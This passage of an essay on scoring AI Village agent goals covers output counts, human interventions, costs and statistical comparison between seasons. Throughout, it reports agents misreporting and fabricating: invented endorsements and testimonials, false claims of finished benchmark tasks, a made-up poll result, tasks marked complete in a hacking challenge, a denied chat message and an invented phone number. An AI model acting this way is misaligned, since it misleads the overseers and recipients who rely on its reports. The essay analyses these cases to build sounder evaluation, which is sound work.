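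Sonnet's mistake can't explain the second batch of emails, which promoted a daily puzzle game. The first five or ten were mostly accurate, but later ones were less so. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had adopted the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each sent seven emails, so a count would rank them equal and far behind the Claude models. But GPT-5's emails contained invented endorsements, while Tekofsky found Gemini's truthful. Gemini may have done the best outreach of any agent despite having one of the lowest counts.

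An email with a false claim is worse than no email, because it can waste the recipient's time and damage the reputation of a charity that never endorsed anything. A count can't go below zero, so the scorer should list these emails separately as harm.

### A survey without an experiment

The agents' September 2025 experiment on human subjects was meant to show how much people trust recommendations from AI. According to the machine-written account in AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 participants. The design had 18 conditions, or versions of the experiment to compare, so each would have had seven people.

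The survey asked participants for the last digit of their birth year, which was supposed to determine their condition. But Opus never built the part that assigned participants to conditions, and discovered this only when it exported the answers on the last day. Tekofsky writes in *Research Robots* that the survey also asked participants how they felt about that digit.

The 39 responses brought the experiment no closer to an answer, and the full 126 it planned to collect wouldn't have either. Counting responses is therefore misleading, because it makes the experiment look 31% finished.

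This case also shows why a scorer must still run the third check on an item that passes the fourth. People do use things that don't work, especially when they can't see the fault. A participant sees only one version of a survey, so they can't tell that there are no others. The agents had run a pilot, but the testers were Opus, Gemini and Sonnet, and Opus took the three responses as a sign that the sample was biased towards young people. Checking whether the exported data had a column for the condition would have been more useful.

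### Subscribers to a newsletter

The Substack goal, which began on 17 November 2025, shows how much a score depends on what it counts. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside observer's account, describes agents that had started their blogs but were spending most of their time debugging code left over from the poverty goal. Nearly all of them would have passed a test that checked only whether they had started a newsletter.

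Claude Opus 4.5 joined the Village on 25 November, more than a week into the goal, and concentrated on blogging. It answered readers' comments and private messages. Its newsletter gained 98 subscribers in one week, making it the most popular of the agents' newsletters.

Subscribers are a better measure than posts because an agent can write posts all day without anyone reading them. However, the subscriber count also depends on which outsiders happen to be around. Tekofsky notes that the Village's viewers often served as the agents' audience. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 only a day before the model joined the Village, and some people may have subscribed out of curiosity about it. Subscribing is free and takes a few seconds, so the number of people who opened later posts would be a good secondary metric.

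### Chess wins by a chess engine

The agents played their chess tournament in December 2025 on Lichess, which records every game. The win counts are therefore reliable, but they don't measure how well the agents play chess, because some of them, including the winner, DeepSeek-V3.2, let the chess engine Stockfish choose their moves.

The machine-written account in AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* calls DeepSeek's bot, which played for more than 24 hours without help, "a real achievement", but doesn't mention Stockfish. The praise is fair if the achievement is programming. Several other agents couldn't reliably make a move by clicking, and GPT-5 spent the whole week failing to log in.

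It is less clear that DeepSeek broke a rule. Lichess forbids computer-assisted players, but an organiser told the agents that this was fine as long as they played only each other. The organiser presumably meant that AI agents could take part, but the instructions didn't spell this out, and an agent could easily have read them as permission to use an engine.

The match counts, 15 for Opus 4.5 and eight for Sonnet, are misleading too. According to the machine-written account, Opus had made 91 moves in total a few minutes before the tournament ended, or about six per match. A typical chess game lasts several times as long, so most of Opus's 15 matches were probably unfinished.

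In another case, the agents may have falsified the count itself. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mentions a hacking challenge in which the Village's agents cheated by simply marking the tasks as completed. The commenter writes as someone involved in the Village, but the comment is weak evidence and gives no numbers.

### The benchmark the agents designed

In July 2025 the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goals and test themselves on it, a task very close to the scorer's own job. According to the machine-written account in AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote nearly the same framework and gave it the same name. The agents then spent ten days on task descriptions, scoring rubrics and categories.

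On 28 July an organiser pointed out that the agents had done almost nothing but edit Google Docs and asked to see them "actually 'doing stuff'". Opus then began to report a finished task about every 25 minutes. It had reported 30 by 1 August and 50 by 7 August, out of roughly 95 for all the agents.

Opus had actually done only a fraction of them, according to Tekofsky's review of 2025, which doesn't give the exact number. For the rest, Tekofsky writes elsewhere, Opus often wrote a description of a document instead of the document, or built a program's interface with nothing behind it. In one case it made a token attempt to test such a program, gave up, and reported success along with some features that didn't exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly reported a working controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot.

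Opus's pace wouldn't have made a scorer suspicious. The Village ran three hours a day at the time, so the five weekdays up to 1 August had room for 36 tasks of 25 minutes, more than the 30 Opus claimed. To check the claim, the scorer would have had to open the programs and press the buttons. Trying ten programs chosen at random would probably have been enough to show that something was badly wrong.

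The benchmark's main flaw was that agents could judge whether they had succeeded at their own tasks. Detailed rubrics don't help, because an agent that believes its program works will give it full marks on any rubric. Having agents mark each other's work would be better, but they often accept what other agents tell them, as they did with the 93 contacts, so a human marker would be safer.

On 30 July, o3 noticed that a row was missing from the master scoresheet. When the goal ended two weeks later, o3 was still searching old versions of the spreadsheet for it.

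### Mistakes and deliberate fabrication

Many of the agents' false reports seem to start as mistakes. When the organisers asked o3, with its memory wiped, to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. An agent can easily drop the word "placeholder" when it condenses its notes, and the invented name then looks real. The organisers found that o3 was much more likely than the other models to invent data and forget that it was fake.

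During the poverty goal, Opus 4.1 had both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet's claim of "social proof" in its notes. It evidently didn't notice that they conflicted and kept using the more convenient one in its emails.

When Tekofsky wrote about these cases, the organisers hadn't noticed any agent stating in its reasoning that it would lie and then doing so. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, for signs of intentional deception. Tekofsky reports that in 64 cases an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did it. For example, agents gave fake web addresses or reported actions they had never taken.

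This is about one summary in 1,700, but it can't be read as the share of reports that are lies. Many of the summaries must be about routine steps such as clicking a button, which give an agent little to lie about. The 64 cases also leave out every false claim that an agent made without stating an intention, and the organisers found no such statement behind the hundreds of outreach emails. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented player numbers for the puzzle game, it wrote in its reasoning only that it was adding growth figures "to demonstrate relevance", and it is hard to say whether that counts as stating an intention.

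Tekofsky doesn't explain how the organisers searched the summaries, who judged the borderline cases or which agents were responsible. Summaries can also leave out the incriminating sentence, so 64 is probably well below the true number of deliberate fabrications. The review is still useful because it found dozens of cases of a behaviour the organisers had missed in months of ordinary reading.

Intent doesn't affect the score, since an exhibit that doesn't open is useless whether the agent lied about it or misread the screen. Intent does matter for fixing the problem, because better memory might stop o3 from forgetting that its data is fake but wouldn't stop an agent from deliberately making up a link.

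False reports are also common outside the Village. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents by giving them broken tools or asking for files that weren't available. The agents often guessed or simulated a result and reported it with confidence, and several created a file and claimed to have downloaded it. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers interacted with agents for two weeks and found several cases in which an agent said it had finished a task but the state of the computer system contradicted the report. The problem therefore can't be due only to the Village's scaffolding or its agents' long memories.

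### Which source to trust

When sources disagree about a result in the Village, a sensible default is for the scorer to trust the platform record most, then an outside observer, then the logs, then the agent's self-report, and last an AI-written summary.

The platform record comes first because an agent's mistaken beliefs don't change it. During the 2025 event goal, viewers got the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should stay in charge. When someone asked for the result, o3 made one up in its own favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the poll and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3. The platform record doesn't come first if the agents can edit it, as they apparently could in the hacking challenge.

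Outside observers can check things that no platform counts. While Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran its merchandise store, it reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up pages on Instagram and Google. A fan checked and emailed Sonnet to say that none of this had happened. Observers can also judge whether an exhibit is interesting or a story is good. They are less reliable with numbers, because they rarely see everything and often estimate.

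The logs are the best evidence of what an agent did, better than an observer's account. Kozobarich describes a game with secret saboteurs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the message with its timestamp. Sonnet kept denying it, and by the end of the day the other agents had lost confidence in their own records, when they should have believed the log.

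Logs are much weaker evidence about the world outside the agents' computers. Kozobarich points out that the logs from the day-long search for the imaginary document proved that the agents had searched, but not that the document existed.

Self-reports can be wrong in either direction, so a scorer can't correct them by subtracting a fixed percentage. Opus 4 overstated its orders in the store contest, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro understated theirs, and the 2026 fundraisers were wrong about the $232 record. A self-report mainly helps a scorer find better evidence. A scorer can check "I published the exhibit at this address" in a minute, but may need an hour to check "the exhibit is live".

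AI-written summaries come last because they repeat the agents' errors, as in the store contest, and add some of their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary of the benchmark goal repeats as fact Opus 4's claim of 50 completed tests. It also says that the agents wrote documents for two weeks before the organiser stepped in, but by its own day numbers it was ten days. Such summaries are still a quick way to find the right day in the logs. If a result appears only in a summary, the scorer should say so beside the number. For example, the museum's figures of 52 and six come from an agent's tally that Claude Sonnet 4.5 quoted in a summary. If the museum is still online, anyone can check the six by opening the main page and counting.

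## Counting human help

People helped the agents with both events, and the headcounts of 23 and 15 don't show which event needed more help. To measure the help, a scorer has to decide what counts as help, list every instance, and find a fair way to add them up.

### What counts as an intervention

An **intervention** is a human act that helps, redirects or unblocks the agents while they work on a goal. Donors, customers and guests do not count as helpers, because they are part of the result. If they did, an event would seem to need more help the more people came. The definition also excludes people doing their ordinary jobs, such as a librarian who answers an email about a room, and automatic reminders from the Village's software. Anything the organisers set up before the goal starts goes on a separate list.

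The scorer also needs a rule for what counts as one intervention. The tallies below count everything a person or group does about one problem as a single intervention, so if three viewers explain the same button, that counts once. The scorer then answers four questions about each intervention.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who gave the help? | Organiser, audience, recruited helper |
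| What did it do? | Advice, unblocking, doing the task, paying, publicity |
| Did the agents ask for it? | Yes, no, unknown |
| Would any agent have needed it? | Yes, no, unclear |

The last question matters most for judging the agents. Even a perfect software agent would need human help when a landlord wants a person's signature or someone has to be at an event in a park, but a better agent wouldn't need a viewer to teach it how to paste a link.

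CAPTCHAs are harder to classify. According to AI Digest's recap of the 2025 event, the Claude models were reluctant to declare themselves "not a robot", and most of the agents couldn't pick out the buses and traffic lights. An agent stopped by a CAPTCHA may therefore have been unwilling or unable to solve it, and a scorer who can't tell which from the logs should answer "unclear".

### The app-publishing run

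The clearest published model comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They mainly measured whether the app was published. They also counted the times a human had to step in, and treated a lower number as better performance. The agent could ask for help at any time, and the team checked on it once a day. The essay version of their paper lists five interventions.

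| What the team did | Why it was necessary | Due to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved two-factor login requests | Apple blocks simulated clicks on them | No |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | Apple's requirements | No |
| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy | No |
| Restarted the agent's software | It had crashed | No, but this was a judgement |
| Suggested using login details the agent already had | The agent had lost track of them | Yes |

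The team classified each intervention as either unavoidable or the result of a limitation of the agent. Three were clearly unavoidable because Apple's rules would have stopped any agent. The lost login details were the agent's fault, although it needed only a hint and then found another way in by itself.

Kapoor and colleagues describe their classification of the crash as a "judgment call". They blamed the infrastructure, which makes sense if the run was a test of the model. But someone who wants to know whether the whole system can publish apps unattended would count the crash as a failure, because the system stopped until a human restarted it. That would raise the number of avoidable interventions from one to two.

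The five interventions don't include the roughly eight person-hours the team spent preparing the agent's computer and accounts. This is reasonable as long as the setup time appears somewhere in the report, as it does here.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also documented their interventions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked agents to answer two research questions from unpublished papers and reported intervening three times: they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite. Extra time and feedback are easy to overlook because nobody touches the agents' work. Here they didn't change the outcome, since the experts who graded the papers rejected both. Humans also provided credentials and set up a repository, which are not among the three interventions, so the count depends on what is considered setup.

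### Help with the 2025 event

The organisers ran the Village outside its usual hours for both events, which counts as help if extra time does. The other entries for 2025 come from the organisers' recap, Schiavo's account, and AI Digest's machine-written timeline, which quotes several of the organisers' messages.

| What people did | Who | Type | Did the agents ask? | Would any agent have needed it? |
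|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told o4-mini to stop making things up | Organiser | Advice | No | No |
| Stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro after 40 near-identical messages | Organiser | Unblocking | No | No |
| Told the agents to drop the venue search and pick a park | Organiser | Advice | No | No |
| Told the agents that they hadn't lost any sign-ups | Organiser | Advice | Unknown | No |
| Ran the Village during the event | Organisers | Unblocking | Unknown | Yes |
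| Livestreamed the event | Helper found by the organisers | Doing the task | Unknown | Yes |
| Reminded the agents that they had no budget | Audience | Advice | No | No |
| Told the agents that the 93 contacts didn't exist | Audience | Advice | No | No |
| Offered to phone a library, then pointed out its online booking | Audience | Advice | Yes | No |
| Coached the agents through CAPTCHAs | Audience | Unblocking | Unknown | Unclear |
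| Taught the agents to paste links | Audience | Advice | Unknown | No |
| Reported that the sign-up form didn't work | Audience | Advice | No | No |
| Hosted the event and read the story aloud | Schiavo, recruited by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doing the task | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the 13 interventions were advice. Nine were avoidable, meaning that a better agent wouldn't have needed them, and four of those nine dealt with things the agents had made up.

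Some of the help made no difference. One viewer gave good advice in pointing out the library's online booking, but the event took place in a park. Viewers also said that the 93 contacts didn't exist, but the search for them continued.

Schiavo's single row covers a lot of work. She brought a laptop and, because the park has poor reception, her own satellite internet connection. She used her earphones as a microphone for the livestream, counted the audience's votes out loud so the agents could follow, and told them about the broken branch of the story.

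The table leaves out the replacement of GPT-4.1 and then o4-mini, which may have helped more than any message the organisers sent. A scorer should report these changes as part of the lineup and not count them again as help. The table also leaves out Schiavo's offer of $100 for supplies at a second gathering, since the first event was over by then.

### Help with the 2026 event

Nearly all the information for 2026 comes from AI Digest's machine-written summary. It rarely includes whether the agents asked for help, so this table has no column for that.

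| What people did | Who | Type | Would any agent have needed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered two venues and signed the rental agreement | Schiavo | Doing the task | Yes |
| Paid for the venue | Presumably AI Digest | Paying | Yes |
| Announced the event in the newsletter | Organisers | Publicity | No |
| Provided text-to-speech software | Organiser | Unblocking | Unclear |
| Provided web hosting and a domain name | Organiser | Unblocking | Unclear |
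| Added a chat room for the live demonstrations | Organiser | Unblocking | No |
| Ran the Village on a Saturday evening | Organisers | Unblocking | Yes |
| Asked the agents to cut duplicate documents | Schiavo | Advice | No |
| Persuaded the agents to allow QR codes in print | Schiavo | Advice | No |
| Suggested a projected page for guests' writing | Schiavo | Advice | No |
| Made header images | Schiavo | Doing the task | No |
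| Did the shopping and printing | Schiavo | Doing the task | Yes |
| Tested the Wi-Fi, microphones and projector | Schiavo | Doing the task | Yes |
| Hosted the evening | Schiavo | Doing the task | Yes |
| Helped with demonstrations and games | Two friends of Schiavo | Doing the task | Yes |
| Reminded the agents to use the text-to-speech command | A helper called George | Advice | No |

Schiavo, the assigned organiser, made half of the 16 interventions. Only four were advice, and none of them corrected an invented fact. In 2025 people mostly told the agents what they were getting wrong, while in 2026 they mostly provided things the agents lacked, such as physical help, money and software.

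The last column takes the agents' plan as given. An event in a park would have needed no payment or rental agreement, as the 2025 agents had shown. A stricter scorer could therefore answer "no" in those two rows, arguing that a resourceful agent would have chosen a free place.

Both tallies are minimums. The recap and the summary cover memorable moments, which rarely include one-line hints in the chat. The agents could also email a helpdesk, but the organisers haven't published a list of the requests and replies. The 2025 goal lasted more than five times as long, so its tally probably misses more. Even so, 16 interventions in six days are hard to reconcile with AI Digest's claim, in the standard caption on its page for the event, that the agents have been "working almost entirely autonomously" since the opening message.

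### Three ways to add it up

A raw count is the simplest measure, but it gives every intervention equal weight. During the 2026 fraundraiser, according to AI Digest's machine-written account, a viewer called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could make a YouTube channel, spotted broken links in the video descriptions, objected to a misleading thank-you generator and suggested that the team build a game. These count as four interventions, but it is unclear whether any brought in a donation. The newsletter for the 2026 event counts as one intervention, but 37 people had signed up by the next morning.

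Counting human hours solves part of this problem. In 2025, Schiavo and the livestreamer both arrived at 6:30 p.m. If they each stayed for two hours, and the emails and organisers' messages took another hour, the event took about five hours of human work, not counting the viewers' time. In 2026, Schiavo and her two friends each helped at the venue for three hours. Schiavo had also worked on the event on each of the five days before. If she spent two hours on it each day, the total is 19 hours, not counting the organisers' work on the newsletter and the software. These are rough guesses, but the 2026 event almost certainly took several times as much human work.

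Counting hours has the opposite weakness, because it makes good advice look trivial. The organisers took about a minute to tell the 2025 agents to pick a park, which ended a venue search that had gone on for weeks. Hours don't measure money either, so the scorer should report it in dollars.

A third measure is a yes-or-no test of whether the goal would have failed without the help. This comes closest to what people want to know, but someone has to guess what would have happened otherwise. The goal probably would have failed without the instruction to pick a park, since the agents had little time left and still no venue. It probably would have succeeded without the livestreamer, because Schiavo could have read the story without a camera.

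The test gives an odd answer when several people could have done the same job. Three people were willing to host the 2025 event, so no single one of them was necessary, but without a host nobody would have read the story. The scorer should therefore apply the test to a kind of help, such as having a person on site, rather than to each helper.

| Measure | 2025 event | 2026 event |
|---|---|---|
| All interventions | At least 13 | At least 16 |
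| Avoidable interventions | At least 9 | At least 7 |
| Human hours | About 5, plus viewers' time | About 20, plus organisers' time |
| Money | None known | Venue, printing and food; amount unknown |
| Would it have failed with nobody on site? | Yes | Yes |

The raw counts are similar, while the hours differ by a factor of about four. The avoidable interventions are the best evidence about the agents, but nine against seven is too small a difference to show that the newer agents needed less correction, especially as the tallies are incomplete.

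It is better to report help and outcome side by side than to combine them into one score, such as guests per human hour. A combined score would reward agents for refusing useful help, and it would be enormous for any event that needed almost no help. For this event, the separate figures are 15 guests, at least seven avoidable interventions, about 20 human hours, and the cost of the venue, which still has to be looked up.

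The yes-or-no test is easier to apply when somebody has tried the task both with and without human help. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked two agents to train a language model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and cheated when they worked without guidance, but one succeeded when a human guided it. Nobody has run a Village event without human help, so applying the test there relies on judgement.

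### Finding help and asking for it

Schiavo hosted both events, but only the 2025 agents had to find her. When she answered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tweet, it replied within 15 minutes with the place, the time and a description of the role. People who run events also recruit volunteers, and nobody counts it against them. A scorer should list help that agents recruited separately from help that organisers assigned, and treat the recruiting as an achievement.

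Penalising an agent for getting help can also lead it to hide problems. In the app-publishing run, the team told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for human input, but that it could freely hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions may have encouraged this. The invented number doesn't appear among the five interventions, so the agent scored better than it would have by asking.

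Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score requests for help in a way that avoids this. They took programming and database tasks and removed or obscured several necessary pieces of information, which they call blockers. The agent can ask a simulated human, which answers only questions that concern a blocker. The score, Ask-F1, combines two fractions. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall (R) is the share of the blockers that its questions resolved:

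Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that never asks gets no credit, because it resolves no blockers. The models Trinh and colleagues tested were poor at asking the right questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to work out what to ask.

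For the 2025 event, Sonnet asked the organisers to phone the library, which made sense because the agents couldn't make calls. o3 never asked, because it believed it had a phone. Any request for help with Gemini's phone account would have been unnecessary once the venue search was over.

Ask-F1 would be hard to calculate for a Village goal, because nobody knows the full list of blockers. The agents can also avoid a blocker by changing their plan, as they did when they moved to a park. A scorer could still go through the logs and count the necessary requests, the unnecessary requests, and the times an agent guessed when it should have asked. Only the last two should count against the agents.

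### When people get in the way

Some human contact makes the goal harder. According to AI Digest's recap of the 2025 event goal, viewers spread a "Liberation protocol", asked the agents for emails about budgies and encouraged them to look at pictures of cats. According to the machine-written timeline, the agents also lost hours to posts about "AI consciousness liberation". In the store contest, viewers invented the market data about squirrels and bears.

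These acts redirect the agents, so they are interventions, but they need their own category. The scorer should record their effect separately from their intent, because the two often differ. The viewer who asked about budgies may only have been having fun. Another viewer suggested that the agents keep diaries, and the organisers couldn't tell whether this would support the agents' memory or distract them.

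The hours the agents lost are a better measure of harm than a count of harmful acts subtracted from helpful ones, since a prank doesn't cancel out a useful hint. Scoring also needs care when one human repairs harm caused by another. According to AI Digest's machine-written summary of the store contest, Claude Opus 4 kept up the "dark overlord" persona for days, until an organiser asked it to stop. If that request counted as ordinary help, a viewer's joke would make the agent look more dependent on humans. The scorer should list the request together with the joke that made it necessary.

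Agents can also deserve credit for how they handle interference. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 spotted spam on the page for guests' writing in time for another agent to remove it. A scorer should count failed attempts to interfere as well as successful ones, because the newer agents work with the chat closed and probably face fewer pranks. They could lose less time than older agents even if they are just as gullible.

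## Comparing scores between model lineups and seasons

The 2026 agents raised about a quarter as much money as the 2025 agents and drew 15 guests instead of 23, even though they were newer models. Tekofsky calls them "way more generally capable" and thinks they also put on the more impressive fundraiser. If that is right, the scores fell while the ability they were meant to reflect rose. Worse conditions or bad luck could explain this, or the newer agents' abilities may have been of little use for these two goals.

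### What else changed

The goals were nearly the same in both years, but most other things differed. The table lists the main differences, with a guess at how each one affected the 2026 result.

| Condition | Fundraisers, 2025 → 2026 | Events, 2025 → 2026 | Probable effect on the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at one time | 4 → 4, then 6 near the end | 4 → 4, plus one during preparation | Small |
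| Runtime hours | 60 to 66 → about 68 | 48 → 20 to 40 before the event | None for the fundraiser, lower for the event |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes → no | Yes → no | Unclear, since viewers both helped and distracted |
| Audience | Hundreds of Twitter followers → about 10 | Over 400 Twitter followers → AI Digest's newsletter | Lower for the fundraiser, higher for the event |
| Novelty | The Village's first → its second | The Village's first → its second | Lower |
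| Messages to strangers | Allowed → only with approval | Allowed → only with approval | Lower |
| Tools | Constant trouble sharing files → websites on GitHub | No voice → text-to-speech and web hosting | Higher |
| Memories carried over | None → notes from earlier goals | Notes and a Twitter account from the fundraiser → notes from earlier goals | Unclear |

Conditions mostly got worse for the fundraiser but were mixed for the event, because the 2026 agents also had a paid venue and an experienced host from the first day. Worse conditions therefore explain the shortfall in donations better than the shortfall in attendance.

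The new tools and memories in the last two rows can each help or hurt. A tool can waste time as well as save it. According to Tekofsky, GPT-5.4 repeatedly used its tool for searching the Village's history to check on the other agents, which was a new kind of busy work. As for memories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought its Twitter followers from the 2025 fundraiser to the 2025 event, while the agents fundraising in 2026 brought a habit of talking to other AIs.

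The table is also incomplete. The organisers keep the Village's software private, but AI Digest offers researchers a collection of logs, the *AI Village dataset*. It includes a dated list of changes to the prompts, tools, memory system and lineup. The organisers tell researchers to read this list before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. Anyone comparing two runs should copy out every entry dated between them.

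A little arithmetic shows why the totals alone can't settle the question. Suppose that the money raised depends on the agents' skill multiplied by how favourable the conditions are. The 2026 total was 0.26 times the 2025 total, so

change in skill × change in conditions = 0.26

If the newer agents were as skilled as the older ones, conditions must have been about a quarter as good. If they were twice as skilled, conditions must have been about an eighth as good, and if they were half as skilled, about half as good. All three explanations fit the totals perfectly. A scorer needs separate evidence about skill or conditions to choose between them.

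### Dollars per hour

Scorers usually compare runs of different lengths by dividing by time, but they first have to know what kind of hour the organisers counted. AI Digest's timeline gives the 2025 fundraiser 66 "agent hours". The pages for two retired agents confirm that these are runtime hours, not a total across agents. AI Digest's *o1* lists 30 active hours for that agent and AI Digest's *GPT-4o* lists 18, and both agents had left by 16 April, two weeks into a campaign of more than five. If 66 were the total for all the agents, only 18 hours would be left for the other five, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked from start to finish.

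o1's 30 hours are odd in another way. It was in the Village for ten weekdays, which at two hours a day makes only 20. The Village may have run for longer in its first two weeks, because 30 hours plus two hours on each of the campaign's remaining 18 weekdays makes exactly 66. The 60 hours in Tekofsky's recap are probably a round figure.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
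| Runtime hours | 60 to 66 | About 68 |
| Dollars per runtime hour | $30 to $33 | $7.50 |
| Agent-hours | 240 to 264 | 272 to 296 |
| Dollars per agent-hour | $7.52 to $8.27 | $1.72 to $1.88 |

The 2026 agent-hours are given as a range because the scorer could include or exclude the two agents that joined for the last few days. In a post, gemini-3-1-pro mistakenly counted 12 agents, which would give 816 agent-hours and only 63 cents per agent-hour.

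Mixing up agent-hours and runtime hours would be a serious mistake here. The 2025 agents raised $7.52 per agent-hour, if the timeline's 66 hours are right, and the 2026 agents raised $7.50 per runtime hour. A scorer who took these figures from different sources without noticing the different units would wrongly conclude that the two campaigns did equally well.

With the same unit for both years, dividing by hours changes almost nothing, since the two campaigns were about equally long.

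The agents didn't raise money at a steady rate, which makes dollars per hour less useful. In its last notes, from about 15 April 2025, o1 recorded a total of $400, and GPT-4o mentioned $355 in its last notes, from about the same time. These are self-reports, but they fit the $300 that the organisers reported after the first week. Based on o1's figure, the agents raised about $13 per runtime hour in the first two weeks and $44 per runtime hour after that.

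On 14 April 2026, after nine weekdays, the 2026 agents had raised about $320, fairly close to the $400 that the 2025 agents had raised after ten weekdays. Roughly 95% of the final gap opened later, when the 2025 agents raised nearly $1,600 more and the 2026 agents only $190.

On 15 and 16 April 2025, the organisers replaced GPT-4o and o1 with the more capable GPT-4.1 and o3, and the money raised per hour then more than tripled. This is weak evidence for the newer models, because GPT-4.1 was little help, o3 mostly made images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did most of the public work, was in both lineups. The campaign might have sped up because more people had heard of it, or because of one large gift.

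Dividing attendance by runtime hours doesn't clearly show which group of agents did better at the events. The 2025 agents drew 0.48 guests per hour. The 2026 agents drew 0.75 if the Village ran four hours a day that week and 0.38 if it ran eight, so the ranking depends on the daily hours, which nobody has published. Even with that information, the ranking would not be very useful, because an extra day of planning doesn't bring a fixed number of extra guests.

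Another problem with dividing by agent-hours is that each additional agent may not add anything. Tekofsky mentions that single agents the organisers tried on Village goals were typically about as effective as the whole Village. If so, dividing by agent-hours makes a large lineup look bad simply for being large. Runtime hours are the better default, reported with the number of agents.

### What the fundraisers cost

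Nobody has published the cost of either campaign, so these figures are estimates. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, written when the Village had four agents, Kokotajlo puts the cost of running it continuously at $400,000 a year. Four agents running continuously for a year make 35,040 agent-hours, so one agent-hour would cost about $11.40. At that price, the 2025 campaign would have cost between $2,700 and $3,000, more than the $1,984 it raised.

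The second estimate uses the store contest's rate of about $7.60 per agent-hour, which is based on Binksmith's figure for June 2026. At that rate, the 2025 campaign cost $1,800 to $2,000 and roughly broke even.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Cost at $11.40 per agent-hour | $2,700 to $3,000 | $3,100 to $3,400 |
| Cost at $7.60 per agent-hour | $1,800 to $2,000 | $2,100 to $2,200 |

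The 2025 campaign may therefore have cost more than it raised, and the 2026 campaign almost certainly cost at least four times what it raised. Neither estimate includes the organisers' wages.

An hourly price is a crude measure because an agent's cost per hour depends heavily on what it is doing. In the app-publishing run by Kapoor and colleagues, the agent spent about $25 on building and submitting the app and about $975 on checking whether Apple had approved it. Partway through, it found a cheaper way to check, and its cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. An agent in the Village that spends the afternoon waiting for replies could have a similarly high or low hourly cost.

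Researchers could make much better estimates from the Village dataset, which lists each agent's token usage (tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge). For agents such as o1 and GPT-4o, whose only goal was the 2025 fundraiser, multiplying that usage by the company's prices at the time would give their share of the campaign's cost.

### How much could be luck

Even if the same agents held the same event twice under the same conditions, they wouldn't get the same number of guests. In the simplest model, many people hear about the event and each has a small, independent chance of coming. Attendance then typically varies by about its square root, so an event that draws 23 people could easily have drawn five more or five fewer.

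For the difference between two such counts, the typical variation, or standard error, is the square root of their sum:

√(23 + 15) ≈ 6.2

The gap between the two events is eight guests, or 1.3 standard errors. Two events with the same underlying appeal would differ by at least this much about one time in four or five. Scientists usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, and many want more.

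Attendance numbers this small can reveal only large differences between lineups. The 2025 event had 23 guests, so the 2026 event would have needed at least 39 or at most 11 for the difference to reach two standard errors. Even if the newer agents had drawn 50% more guests than the older ones, the difference could plausibly have been due to chance.

The donor numbers are just as inconclusive. There were up to 26 donors in 2025, according to the supporter counts in *🚨 Last Chance to Make a Difference! 🚨*, and 17 in 2026, a difference of 1.4 standard errors.

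The money is harder to test because gifts vary in size. If the number of donors is random, the standard error of a total is about the square root of the sum of the squared gifts, so one large gift matters much more than several small ones. Only the averages are public, but they are enough to work out two extreme cases:

- If all the donors in a given year gave the same amount, the standard error of the difference is about $410. The gap of $1,474 is then 3.6 standard errors, far too large to blame on luck.
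- If one donor in 2025 gave about $1,230 and the other 25 gave about $30 each, the standard error is about $1,250. The same gap is then only 1.2 standard errors.

The evidence that the 2025 campaign really did better could therefore be strong or weak, depending on 26 amounts that the organisers could look up. The jump in donations after mid-April 2025 makes a large gift somewhat more plausible, but a growing number of ordinary donors could also explain it.

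All these calculations understate the uncertainty, because people don't decide independently whether to come to an event. In 2025, for example, Schiavo knew most of the guests. If guests always came in pairs, the standard error for attendance would rise from 6.2 to 8.7, and the gap of eight guests would be smaller than one standard error. Larger groups would make the gap even less informative. Donors come in groups too, for example when somebody shares a donation page with friends.

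Each lineup ran only once, so the scores also depend on luck in what the agents did. The square-root rule covers only luck in who turns up. In a second run, the 2025 agents might have found a venue, or chosen a park in the first week and spent a month inviting people. o3 might not have invented a mailing list. Schiavo might not have seen Sonnet's tweet, and many of the people she knew might have stayed at home. Nobody can estimate this variation from one run per lineup, but it could easily be larger than everything the square-root rule covers.

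### Comparing agents within one goal

The organisers have better evidence of progress than the 2025 and 2026 totals. Tekofsky's claim that late-2025 agents did better than earlier ones rests partly on two goals that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet pursued side by side: the chess tournament (15 matches to eight) and the museum (18 exhibits to eight).

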